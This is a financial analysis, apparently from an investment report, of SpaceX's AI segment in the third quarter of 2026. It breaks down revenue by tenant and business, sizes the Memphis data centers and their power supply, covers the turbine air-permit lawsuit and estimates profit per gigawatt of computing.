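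In October, Musk also argued that SpaceX is safer than other companies that rent out computers. He said that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers, and that most of the more than 200 neoclouds would fail or merge, whereas SpaceX has Starlink and its rockets. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with his claim that demand far exceeds supply, since companies with scarce machines to rent should be able to borrow. Both claims can be true if lenders doubt that the shortage will last, but then they disagree with Musk, and SpaceX's short contracts depend on the shortage lasting.

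Starlink's profits would help SpaceX survive the loss of a large tenant, but they wouldn't replace the lost rent. The Connectivity segment's operating income in the third quarter was $2.4 billion, about 25% of what Anthropic has agreed to pay each quarter starting in December.

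## How much of the $7.56 billion came from each source?

Solutions and infrastructure brought in $7.022 billion, or 93% of the segment's revenue, and advertising brought in $538 million, or 7%, as EconoTimes reported from the company's filing. The coverage doesn't break down solutions and infrastructure revenue among cloud customers, Cursor, Grok and X subscriptions, but the contract terms and second-quarter results allow estimates of the main parts.

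### Rent from cloud customers

SiliconANGLE reported that cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter. The reports cited here don't include an equivalent figure for the third quarter, so the estimate has to start from the customers.

**Anthropic contributed about $5.03 billion.** This is what Customer B paid, and almost all of it should be cloud revenue. SpaceX's second-quarter filing linked Customer B to the AI segment alone, according to an analysis by The Primer Desk (2026). Anthropic may also buy a few advertisements on X, but not enough to matter here.

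**Google accounted for less than $1.46 billion**, the level at which SpaceX would have had to report it as a large customer. Google was still paying a reduced fee, and it seems to have started slowly. In the second quarter, cloud customers other than Anthropic brought in only about $0.1 billion, about a tenth of Google's full monthly fee of $920 million. If Google's revenue had then risen in even monthly steps from a tenth of the full fee in June to the whole fee in October, it would have come to about $1.52 billion for July to September (0.92 × (0.325 + 0.55 + 0.775)). That is above the reporting threshold, so SpaceX probably delivered a large part of Google's machines late in the quarter.

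**Reflection AI contributed up to about $0.5 billion.** Its $6.3 billion contract comes to $175 million a month, or about $0.5 billion a quarter, if spread evenly over three years. The three-year term is an assumption based on the length of the other contracts. The low end is zero because it is not public when Reflection began paying.

Together these give a range of $5.0 billion to $7.0 billion. The top of the range can't be right, because it would leave nothing in the solutions and infrastructure line for Cursor, Grok or X subscriptions. Estimating those businesses' revenue separately and subtracting it from the line narrows the range.

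### Cursor

Anysphere, an American startup, launched its AI assistant, Cursor, in 2023. By April 2026, Cursor had more than a million daily users, according to PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that more than 3,000 customers each paid at least $100,000 a year for Cursor.

Cursor has relied mainly on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though it is developing its own. Some of what programmers pay for Cursor therefore goes to Anthropic, SpaceX's largest tenant, so the two companies now pay each other. SpaceX's payments to Anthropic are a cost and don't reduce SpaceX's revenue.

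#### The purchase

SpaceX announced on 21 April 2026 that it would either buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for work the companies would do together. PitchBook was skeptical of the deal and interpreted it as a bet that a lack of computing power was holding Cursor's product back, with the $10 billion payment as a hedge. According to Quartz (2026), Cursor had been raising $2 billion from investors at a valuation above $50 billion, so SpaceX's purchase price was less than 20% above that valuation.

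SpaceX committed to the full purchase in mid-June, a few days after its shares began trading. The deal took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). Nordqvist's *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (2026) gives the same date and reports that Anysphere became a wholly owned subsidiary.

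SpaceX paid in its own shares, so the deal used none of the cash from the June share sale. The number of shares depended on SpaceX's average price over the seven trading days before closing, from 5 to 13 August. On 5 August, the day after the second-quarter results, the shares fell 13.6% to close at $108.27, according to The Primer Desk. At that price, $60 billion is about 554 million shares, or 4% of the company. This is only an estimate, because the companies used the seven-day average. When SpaceX signed the agreement in June, its shares traded at roughly $201, according to Barchart. At that price, the deal would have taken only about 300 million shares and diluted existing shareholders less.

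#### Cursor's revenue in the quarter

SpaceX's accounts include Cursor's revenue only from 14 August, the day the deal closed, so they count it for 48 of the quarter's 92 days.

American accounting rules normally require a public company to report how much revenue an important acquisition has added since closing. Press reports on the quarter don't give this number, but several reports from before the purchase give Cursor's annualized revenue. Multiplying each figure by 48/365 gives an estimate of how much Cursor added in the third quarter.

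| Annualized revenue | Basis | Revenue over 48 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.6 billion | Barchart, June | $0.34 billion |
| $3 billion | The Decoder, end of April | $0.39 billion |
| $4 billion | SentiSense and Parameter, June | $0.53 billion |
| $6 billion | assumes growth continued at its spring pace | $0.79 billion |

The most likely of the reported figures is $4 billion, which appears in SentiSense's *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion in All-Stock Deal* and an article by Parameter. Neither outlet is a strong source, and they may have copied the same announcement. But the figure fits Cursor's earlier growth, from $2 billion in February to $3 billion at the end of April. Barchart's $2.6 billion would mean that sales shrank between April and June, so Barchart probably repeated an older number.

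The $6 billion row is a high-end guess. Cursor added about $1 billion of annualized revenue in the six or seven weeks before mid-June. Another twelve weeks at that pace would have brought its annualized revenue close to $6 billion by early September, the middle of the period when Cursor's revenue counts.

Cursor therefore contributed between $0.3 billion and $0.8 billion, probably a little over $0.5 billion. The figure could be lower than Cursor's annualized revenue suggests if it and SpaceX had been paying each other before the deal, because payments between two companies no longer count as revenue once they merge. The two had worked together on the Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 models, and Cursor used SpaceX's computers to develop its own models, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. How much they paid each other, if anything, is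 not public.

#### Why acquired revenue is different

If a bakery with $100,000 of yearly sales buys another with $50,000, its sales rise by half, even though the two shops together sell as much bread as before. The extra $50,000 is real revenue, but an investor can't tell from it whether more people want the bread. Analysts therefore separate acquired growth from organic growth, which is growth in the businesses a company already had.

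Excluding Cursor makes little difference to SI's growth rate. Without it, the segment's revenue would have been 8.3 to 8.9 times its level a year earlier, instead of 9.3 times. Cursor accounts for 7% to 16% of the $5.0 billion increase since the second quarter.

Cursor's revenue matters more for the claim that AI now brings in over half of SpaceX's revenue. SI's revenue was $545 million higher than that of the other two segments combined (7,560 − 7,015), and Cursor likely contributed almost exactly that much. Without the purchase, SI's revenue would have been about equal to theirs. Musk told employees in August, "Our AI revenue will exceed all other SpaceX revenue by September," according to Channel Insider, which cited Bloomberg. AI revenue may have passed that mark for the quarter as a whole only because of Cursor.

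The fourth quarter will include Cursor for all 92 days. Even if Cursor gains no customers, the additional 44 days will raise SI's revenue by about $0.5 billion ($4 billion × 44/365). Year-over-year comparisons will have the same problem until the second half of August 2027, when both years' figures will include Cursor.

Some of Cursor's own growth may also have come from buying other companies. It bought Graphite in December 2025 and announced on 13 August, the day before its own sale closed, that Firetiger had joined it, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Separating Cursor's growth from SpaceX's will now be even harder, because Cursor expects SpaceX's chips to help it build stronger models that are cheaper to run. Both companies will have helped win any customers those models attract.

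### Grok, X subscriptions and data

The remainder of solutions and infrastructure revenue comes from Grok, X subscriptions and outside companies that pay for X's data. Grok's use of that data brings in no revenue, because SpaceX owns both.

The prospectus's count of about 550 million monthly users for X and Grok is a poor basis for estimating revenue, because most people use such services for free. A better estimate would need the number of subscribers and how much they pay. At an assumed average of $10 a month, each million subscribers would bring in $30 million a quarter. If none of the revenue came from businesses or data, $0.5 billion would require about 17 million subscribers, or 3% of the monthly users. That share is not implausible, but the calculation is hardly evidence that revenue was actually $0.5 billion.

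The second-quarter results are more useful because SpaceX did not yet own Cursor. Subtracting the $1.6 billion of cloud revenue from the segment's $2,561 million leaves about $961 million for advertising, subscriptions, Grok and data. If advertising was between its 2025 quarterly average ($461 million) and its level in the third quarter of 2026 ($538 million), then subscriptions, Grok and data brought in between $423 million and $500 million, give or take $50 million because the cloud figure is rounded.

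The solutions and infrastructure line averaged $339 million a quarter in 2025, so these businesses were already growing by the second quarter of 2026. ICT Business likewise listed Grok and X subscriptions, along with the cloud agreements, as a cause of the segment's growth in its report on that quarter's results.

A reasonable range for Grok and X subscription revenue in the third quarter is $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion. The low end assumes no growth since the second quarter, and the high end assumes growth of 60% or more in three months. SpaceX cited wider use of Grok, but much more growth than that seems unlikely because, according to Advisor Perspectives, Musk's AI unit had won few business customers before the Cursor deal and had gone through several rounds of job cuts and restructuring. Business sales of Grok were probably small for the same reason. The published figures don't divide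 the total between Grok and X, so a sharp rise in Grok subscriptions could be hiding a fall in X's, or the reverse.

### Advertising on X

Advertising is the only part of the segment for which SpaceX's accounts give separate figures over several years. Because of the way the companies merged, the figures (in millions of dollars) go back to 2023, the first full year after Musk bought Twitter.

| Period | Advertising | Other SI revenue | Advertising's share |
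| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 2,323 | 638 | 78% |
| 2024 | 1,728 | 892 | 66% |
| 2025 | 1,844 | 1,357 | 58% |
| Q3 2026 | 538 | 7,022 | 7% |

X's advertising revenue fell by 26% in 2024 and rose by 7% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 17% above the quarterly average for 2025 but still 7% below the quarterly average for 2023.

One quarter is weak evidence of how strong that recovery is. The football World Cup ended in July, and the campaign for November's congressional elections was under way by September. Either could have brought X advertising that won't return in 2027. The comparison also uses an average for 2025, although advertising usually varies with the season.

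In 2025, advertising on X brought in 58% of the revenue of what SpaceX then called its AI segment. Advertising now brings in more money than it did then, but its share has fallen to 7% because the segment's other revenue has grown to about 21 times its 2025 quarterly average ($7,022 million ÷ $339 million).

### How much of it is data-center revenue?

The estimates for Cursor, Grok and X make it possible to narrow the range for cloud revenue. Starting from the $7.02 billion of solutions and infrastructure revenue:

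- The low estimate subtracts $0.79 billion for Cursor and $0.8 billion for Grok, X subscriptions and data, which leaves $5.4 billion.
- The high estimate subtracts $0.34 billion and $0.4 billion, which leaves $6.3 billion.

Subtracting Anthropic's $5.03 billion from that leaves $0.4 billion to $1.3 billion for Google, Reflection and any other tenants, which is consistent with the limit on Google's revenue. In the table below, "disclosed" numbers come from SpaceX's accounts and "derived" numbers are estimates or calculations. The derived amounts have to add up to the disclosed totals, so they can't all be at the top of their ranges.

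| Source | Revenue, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Share of SI | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solutions and infrastructure, total | 7.022 | 93% | disclosed |
| Cloud services, total | 5.4–6.3 | 72–83% | derived |
| Cloud services: Anthropic | 5.03 | 67% | derived |
| Cloud services: Google, Reflection and others | 0.4–1.3 | 5–17% | derived |
| Cursor, from 14 August | 0.3–0.8 | 5–10% | derived |
| Grok, X subscriptions and data, total | 0.4–0.8 | 5–11% | derived |
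| Grok subscriptions | – | – | unknown |
| Business and government sales of Grok | – | – | unknown |
| X subscriptions | – | – | unknown |
| Data licensing | – | – | unknown |
| Advertising | 0.538 | 7% | disclosed |
| SI segment | 7.560 | 100% | disclosed |

Describing the whole $7.56 billion as data-center revenue therefore overstates the rent by $1.3 billion to $2.1 billion. Even $1.3 billion is more than the entire segment took in a year earlier. The press coverage makes this mistake easy. Gerut, for example, wrote that the segment includes computing capacity "leased to Claude-maker Anthropic, Google, Grok, and X", which a reader could take to mean that Grok and X are tenants like Anthropic and Google. Grok and X are parts of SpaceX, and their revenue comes from subscribers and advertisers.

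Grok and Cursor customers are buying software, and SpaceX could lose them to a better chatbot or code editor even if computing capacity stayed scarce. A looser definition of data-center revenue could still include some of what they pay, because both products run partly on SpaceX's machines.

The common description is much more accurate for the segment's growth. Cloud revenue rose by between $3.8 billion and $4.7 billion from the second quarter to the third, which is 77% to 94% of SI's increase. The error matters most in calculations of what SpaceX earns per chip or per gigawatt, where using $7.56 billion as the rent gives a result 20% to 40% too high.

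## Which data centers earned the money?

The $5.4 billion to $6.3 billion of cloud revenue came from Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's two data centers in the Memphis area. Colossus II, which is newer and much larger, probably earned more than half of it.

### How SpaceX built the two sites

xAI opened Colossus in 2024 in a disused appliance factory, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. Colossus II followed in stages. In the table below, the chip counts, power and build times come from the prospectus that SpaceX filed in June. The dates in the last column come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements.

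| Group of chips | Nvidia GPUs | Power | Build time | Running by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus, first | about 100,000 H100 | 130 MW | 122 days | September 2024 |
| Colossus II, first | about 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 91 days | October 2025 |
| Colossus II, second | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 64 days | April 2026 |
| Colossus II, third | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | not given | June 2026 |

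Colossus also grew after it opened. By February 2025 it had the computing power of 200,000 H100s, as Epoch AI estimated.

SpaceX compared its build times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt (MW) data center on undeveloped land. The comparison favors SpaceX, because Colossus already had a building and the 64 days cover only an addition to a working site. The 91 days for the first part of Colossus II probably don't cover the whole build either. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), workers were clearing land at the end of February 2025 and the first chips were running by mid-October, almost eight months later. That is still about a third of the benchmark time, for about twice the power.

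The GB200 and GB300 belong to a newer generation than the H100. By Epoch AI's conversion, each GB200 at Colossus II has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s (278,000 ÷ 110,000). It draws about 1.5 times as much power (1.9 kilowatts against 1.3), so it provides about 70% more computing per watt than an H100. In June, Colossus II had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, more than five times what Colossus had in February 2025.

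SpaceX cools its chips with liquid, which carries heat away more efficiently than air, and other equipment then removes the heat from the building. At Colossus II, satellite images from September 2025 showed 121 air-cooled chillers, which are refrigeration machines. Epoch AI calculated that they could support about 200 MW of computing. SpaceX has since added dry coolers, large banks of fans that blow outside air over the pipes. Outside analysts can count this equipment from above, so it is one of their main clues to how much computing the buildings contain.

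### Nameplate compute and other measures of size

SpaceX's installed capacity more than quadrupled in 15 months.

| Date | Nameplate compute |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-2025 | 0.4 GW |
| 31 March 2026 | 1.0 GW |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.4 GW |
| 30 September 2026 | 1.7 GW |

Fortune reported the two mid-year figures, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives the latest. The 0.4 GW in mid-2025 was probably all at Colossus, since Colossus II had no chips running until the autumn.

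Nameplate compute counts each GPU's share of the server around it but leaves out cooling, lighting and losses in the wiring. It also includes installed chips that are not yet switched on.

Other measures give quite different numbers for the same machines. These are the figures for Colossus II in June 2026:

- The GPU servers needed at least 830 MW, by Epoch AI's estimate. This is the closest equivalent to nameplate compute.
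- IT power was 946 MW. It covers all the computing hardware, which presumably means networking and storage as well as the GPU servers.
- Total facility power, with cooling and electrical losses, was about 1,320 MW at its peak. This is a calculation that uses Epoch AI's standard multiplier of 1.4 for companies other than the hyperscalers.
- The power the site drew from the grid was lower, by an amount that is not public, because gas turbines supplied much of the electricity and data centers don't always run at full capacity.

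SpaceX's figures and Epoch AI's roughly agree. The estimates of 0.4 GW for Colossus and 0.83 GW for Colossus II add up to 1.23 GW, compared with the 1.4 GW that SpaceX reported for the end of June. Chips that were not yet running or errors in the estimates could explain the gap. Epoch AI says its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

In November, Colossus II was the second-largest AI data center in operation by IT power, at 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, was first at 1,037 MW. Colossus II had been ahead until 19 October, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded New Carlisle's growth from 910 MW. But New Carlisle's computing power, equal to about 818,000 H100s, is less than that of Colossus II.

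Even the ranking by power is uncertain. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution images of Colossus II date from June, and SpaceX added 0.3 GW of nameplate compute over the following three months. If most of that went into Colossus II, the site still had more power than New Carlisle in October. SpaceX was still building there. In early October it offered employees 20% extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven, EconoTimes reported, citing an email that Business Insider had seen.

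### Which machines SpaceX rents out and which it keeps

SpaceX has not published how it divides its capacity between customers and its own models, but there is some evidence of who uses each site.

Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus, and Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX's own AI unit as the users of Colossus II. Reflection AI rents GB300 chips at Colossus II under an agreement signed on 22 June, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. The location of Google's chips isn't public, but they are probably the newest ones, which are at Colossus II. Google ordered about 110,000 chips, the same number as in each of the first two groups there. It pays about $11.50 per chip per hour ($8,400 ÷ 730 hours), while the median neocloud rate in SpaceX's prospectus was $3.33 for 2025.

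SpaceX also trains Grok at Colossus II. Before SpaceX bought it, Cursor trained its Composer model there under an April agreement. Measured AI reported that Cursor provided data and intellectual property instead of paying rent, so the deal probably added little to SpaceX's revenue.

#### An estimate of what each site earned

If Anthropic rented all of Colossus at the 2025 median rate, 200,000 H100s would have brought in about $1.5 billion in the third quarter (200,000 × $3.33 × 2,208 hours). The site may have more chips, because 0.4 GW is enough power for about 300,000 H100s, which would have brought in $2.2 billion.

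Colossus therefore earned between a quarter and two-fifths of the cloud revenue, and Colossus II earned the rest. The rental rate is the weakest part of this estimate, because a chip shortage could have raised rents for old machines as well as new ones. Colossus would have earned half the total only if it had 300,000 chips and each rented for more than $4 an hour.

#### An estimate of what is left for Grok

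The same approach gives a rough estimate of how much capacity customers were using. Google's full fee is about $25,000 per chip per quarter, and a GB300 draws about 2 kilowatts. If Anthropic paid Google's rate at Colossus II, it rented between 113,000 and 141,000 chips there for its $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion, or 0.2 to 0.3 GW of capacity. The table applies the same method to the other tenants and to the fees due from December. Its figures are in gigawatts. All are estimates except the installed total for the third quarter, which is the average of SpaceX's figures for the start and end of the quarter.

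| Use | Third quarter | December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic at Colossus | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic at Colossus II | 0.2–0.3 | 0.6 |
| Google and Reflection | up to 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Left for SpaceX | 0.75–0.9 | 0.75 |
| Installed | 1.55 | 2.0 |

The December total is based on SpaceX's forecast of just over two gigawatts by the end of the year, which Fortune (2026) reported in August.

On these numbers, SpaceX kept about half of its capacity for itself in the third quarter and will keep a little over a third in December. The amount it keeps barely changes, so nearly all the new capacity goes to tenants. If Anthropic pays more per chip than Google does, it is renting fewer chips than estimated here, and SpaceX is keeping more.

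Grok doesn't seem to be short of computers. Musk guessed that training would need about 10% of capacity, which would be 0.2 GW in December, well under the 0.75 GW left over. The remaining 0.55 GW has to run Grok for users and supply Cursor, and it includes chips that are not yet running. Even so, it is about 1.4 times the total capacity of SpaceX's AI business in mid-2025.

### Gas turbines and batteries

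A new data center of this size normally has to wait for electricity. The local utility must check that the grid can carry the extra load and then often has to build power lines and substations, which can take years. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* said the power supply at xAI's sites lagged behind the chips.

SpaceX gets around the wait by generating electricity beside the data center. Engineers call this "behind-the-meter" power because it doesn't pass through the utility's meter. For Colossus II, the company installed gas turbines on the Mississippi side of the state line, possibly to get faster approval, Epoch AI suggested. The turbines were in place but not fully connected in early September 2025. By mid-October they appeared to be connected, and the first chips were running. Epoch AI calculated that by June 2026 the site's power equipment could support about 900 MW of IT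 power, nearly all that the site needed.

Some of the turbines sit on trucks, so the company can bring them in quickly and move them later. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) wrote in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX now builds so fast that it often finds the power for a site during construction. The sites also use utility power. SpaceX says that it connects to the grid over time, and it has pledged to pay for the new lines and equipment its data centers require.

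When thousands of chips train one model, they start and pause their calculations together, so the site's demand for power can jump or drop within seconds. Turbines can't follow such swings well, but batteries can absorb the surplus when demand drops and release it when demand rises.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that SpaceX was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of battery storage at Colossus II, and that it could soon be the largest battery installation in the world. Fully charged, the batteries could run the whole site at its June size of 1.32 gigawatts for about four and a half hours. That would cover a short failure, but the batteries need recharging and can't replace the turbines.

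### The lawsuit over air permits

The NAACP, an American civil rights organization, has sued in federal court over the turbines that let SpaceX build quickly. It alleges that xAI installed and ran dozens of gas turbines to power Colossus II without the air permits required by the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*.

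Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* put the alleged annual pollution at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

xAI asked the court to dismiss the case for three main reasons:

- It argued that the turbines are "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, a category that would exempt them from the permits in question.
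- It argued that the NAACP had no right to bring the suit.
- It argued that the Clean Air Act violates the Constitution by letting private groups enforce it, a job that xAI says belongs to the government.

The Justice Department sided with xAI and claimed the power to end the suit by itself. In October, Judge Debra Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi let the department join the case but rejected that claim, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

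On 30 October, Brown also rejected all three of xAI's arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Her ruling on mobile sources matters most for the business, because SpaceX could otherwise have kept adding truck-mounted turbines without these permits. She didn't decide whether xAI broke the law. xAI had asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, saying the American military relies on Grok to choose targets.

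A court made all of these decisions. The reports cited here don't describe a permit decision by Mississippi's environmental regulator. In *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), Earthjustice, an environmental law group that welcomed the October ruling on the Justice Department's claim, called such suits a backstop for when regulators fail to hold polluters to account.

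*Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026), the latest of these reports, showed the suit still going forward on 3 November. As far as published reports show, liability was still undecided at the start of December.

SpaceX also faces noise complaints. Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that it was trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes to settle those complaints and to house construction workers.

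If the NAACP wins, the court could fine the company, require pollution controls or order it to stop using turbines that lack permits. A fine would probably be small compared with the rent. An order to switch off many turbines would be far more serious, because Colossus II would need replacement power from the grid or permitted generators to keep its tenants' machines running.

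## Does the segment make money?

The Super Intelligence segment made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, or 5.7% of its revenue. Connectivity's operating profit was 45% of its revenue ($2,367 million ÷ $5,248 million). Super Intelligence looks much more profitable on adjusted EBITDA and much less profitable on cash, because it spent $16.44 billion on chips, buildings and power equipment, more than twice its revenue.

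### Profit, EBITDA and cash

The table shows how much the measures differ, in billions of dollars. The first-quarter operating loss and the second-quarter adjusted EBITDA come from Bavto (2026). The third-quarter figures marked "about" are estimates.

| Measure | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | – | 1.1 | about 5 |
| Operating income | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
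| Capex | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Adjusted EBITDA minus capex | – | −14.7 | about −11.4 |

Reports on the third quarter give adjusted EBITDA only for SpaceX as a whole. It was $8.8 billion, according to Wheatley, or $6.0 billion more than operating income. In the second quarter, the two older segments accounted for about $1.3 billion of the difference between the two measures. If they accounted for $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion of it in the third, SI accounted for the other $4.4 billion to $4.7 billion. Adding that to SI's operating income gives adjusted EBITDA of $4.8 billion to $5.1 billion, about two-thirds of the segment's revenue.

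Depreciation accounts for most of the gap. eToro's *SpaceX Information Leaflet* (2026) shows that SpaceX also adds back share-based employee pay, write-downs and restructuring charges. Paying employees in shares uses no cash, but it is still a cost to shareholders because they end up owning a smaller part of the company.

SI's depreciation was probably between $3.6 billion and $4 billion. SpaceX's two figures for earnings per share differ by 10 cents, or about $1.3 billion in total, because of share-based pay and similar costs. Subtracting that from the company's $6.0 billion gap leaves $4.7 billion for depreciation. The older segments probably accounted for $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of the $4.7 billion, since they had $3.2 billion of depreciation in all of 2025. SI's share includes amortization, which is depreciation for things like software and customer lists, and some of that amortization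 probably came from buying Cursor.

SI's profitability is improving, although its margin is only 5.7%. Its costs rose by $4.6 billion in a year, EconoTimes reported, while its revenue rose by $6.7 billion. About a third of each extra dollar of revenue therefore became operating profit, as it did between the second quarter and the third.

### Why profit lags behind spending

A company doesn't depreciate a machine until it is ready for use. Suppose the company in the earlier example pays $100 million for chips in January but can't switch them on until July. The whole $100 million leaves its bank account in January, but depreciation starts in July, so the first year's profit falls by only $10 million, half a year's depreciation.

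Accountants call such equipment "construction in progress." The reports cited here don't give SI's balance, but it must be large, given the segment's capex. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts SpaceX's cost per gigawatt at $22.5 billion to $34.5 billion. The 0.3 GW SpaceX added in the third quarter should therefore have cost $7 billion to $10 billion, but it spent $16.4 billion. So at least $6 billion probably went into equipment that wasn't running by the end of September.

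The total could be as high as $20 billion, because the segment's capex since it began building adds up to $58.8 billion and 1.7 GW at the low cost accounts for only $38 billion of that. The figure of $34.5 billion per gigawatt is total capex divided by installed gigawatts, so it is too high if any construction is unfinished, as Cape Fear Advisors acknowledged.

If $20 billion of equipment entered service and lasted five years, depreciation would rise by $1 billion a quarter, more than twice SI's operating income. SpaceX would also start collecting rent on that equipment, so the segment wouldn't necessarily return to a loss. Anthropic's fee alone is due to rise by more than $4 billion a quarter.

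The segment's profit also depends on how long SpaceX assumes its chips will last. The coverage doesn't give that number, but figures from the second quarter, before Cursor complicated the accounts, allow a rough check. SI's add-backs that quarter were about $2.4 billion, or $9.4 billion a year. Its average installed capacity of 1.2 GW would have cost $27 billion to $41 billion. If all the add-backs were depreciation, the assets had an average life of about three to four and a half years. Some of the add-backs were share-based pay, so the true figure is longer, and five years would fit. A much longer life would be hard to reconcile with these numbers, so SpaceX doesn't seem to be producing its profit by assuming that its chips will last unusually long.

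### What one gigawatt costs and earns

A worked example shows what it takes for a data center to make money. Its inputs are as follows.

- **Cost: $37 billion.** This is what one gigawatt would cost at the rate Cape Fear Advisors calculated for a site of the neocloud Nscale. About $28 billion of it is equipment, and the example treats the other $9 billion as buildings and power supply that last 15 years.
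- **Running costs: $2 billion a year.** This is an assumption. With cooling and losses, the site would draw up to 1.4 GW, or 12.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $0.9 billion at 7 cents each. The remaining $1.1 billion is for staff, repairs, insurance and local taxes.
- **Rent: $12 billion to $50 billion a year.** MacroBusiness' *Can SpaceX Disrupt AI Data Centres?* (2026), citing estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the yearly revenue from one gigawatt at about $12 billion under a neocloud's long-term contracts, almost $30 billion on demand, and almost $50 billion under SpaceX's contract with Google.

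At a rent of $12 billion a year, the site has $10 billion left after running costs, so it takes 3.7 years to recover the $37 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, depreciation is $5.6 billion a year for the equipment and $0.6 billion for the buildings, which leaves a yearly operating profit of $3.8 billion (12 − 2 − 6.2). The table repeats the calculation, in billions of dollars a year, for other rents and for equipment that lasts only three years.

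| Rent | Years to recover the cost | Profit if chips last 5 years | Profit if chips last 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.8 | 41.8 | 38.1 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 18.1 |
| 12 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 1.8 | −1.9 |
| 8 | 6.2 | −0.2 | −3.9 |

How long the chips last determines whether the project is worth doing at a neocloud's price, but it hardly matters at Google's, where the rent pays for the whole site in about nine months. With three-year chips and $12 billion of rent, the owner has collected $30 billion by the time the chips are worthless, $7 billion less than it spent. The owner breaks even in the accounts only because the buildings and power supply still have 12 years of use left.

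The $10 billion row is Google's price reduced by 80%. MacroBusiness used a fall of that size as its worst case, in which the supply of computing capacity quadruples and total spending on it stays the same. It guessed that demand would grow considerably as prices fell, and didn't predict the worst case.

The example is less profitable if the site costs more or if interest is included. MacroBusiness assumed a cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, but warned that the true figure could be almost half or almost double that. At $50 billion, with the same split between equipment and buildings, a site that rents for $12 billion a year earns $1.6 billion a year if the chips last five years and loses $3.5 billion if they last three. The table also leaves out interest. Borrowing the original $37 billion at an assumed 6% would cost $2.2 billion in the first year, more than half the profit at a $12 billion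 rent.

Rents may also change partway through. If a tenant pays Google's price for six months and then leaves, the owner has recovered $24 billion of its $37 billion. If it finds a new tenant at $12 billion a year, it recovers the rest about 16 months later. If it can't find one, it loses at least $13 billion. High early rents therefore protect SpaceX considerably against falling prices, but much less against having no tenant.

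### SpaceX's revenue per gigawatt

SpaceX's cloud revenue was $5.4 billion to $6.3 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $22 billion to $25 billion. SpaceX had an average of 1.55 GW installed, so it earned $14 billion to $16 billion a year per gigawatt. Cape Fear Advisors arrived at about $15 a watt, or $15 billion per gigawatt.

Another gigawatt of chips wouldn't bring in more advertising on X or more Cursor subscriptions, so dividing the whole segment's revenue by its capacity, which gives $19.5 billion per gigawatt, doesn't show what an added gigawatt would earn.

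The $15 billion average is far below Google's price mainly because SpaceX kept about half of its machines for itself. If tenants used 0.65 to 0.8 GW, as estimated earlier, each gigawatt they rented brought in a little over $30 billion a year. This figure is rough because the estimate of how much Anthropic rents assumes it pays Google's price at Colossus II.

Johnsen's claim that new equipment earns back its cost in less than a year is plausible for the best contracts but not for everything SpaceX builds. With the example's costs, machines rented at Google's price earn back their cost in nine months, and rented machines in general take a little over a year. The whole fleet, including the half that earns no rent, takes almost three years.

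The segment's cloud business appears to be profitable, but losses in its other businesses appear to use up most of that profit. In the example, owning and running 1.55 GW with five-year chips would cost about $3.2 billion a quarter (8.2 × 1.55 ÷ 4). Cloud revenue would cover that and leave a profit of $2.2 billion to $3.1 billion, even if it also had to pay for Grok's machines. SI's total costs were $7.1 billion, so about $3.9 billion went on everything else, such as developing Grok, running X and Cursor, and paying employees in shares. Those other businesses brought in at most $2.2 billion and, on this estimate, lost $1.8 billion to $2.7 billion in the quarter.

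If the chips last three years, the profit on renting falls to between $0.8 billion and $1.7 billion, still more than the $431 million the segment reported.

### How SpaceX pays for the machines

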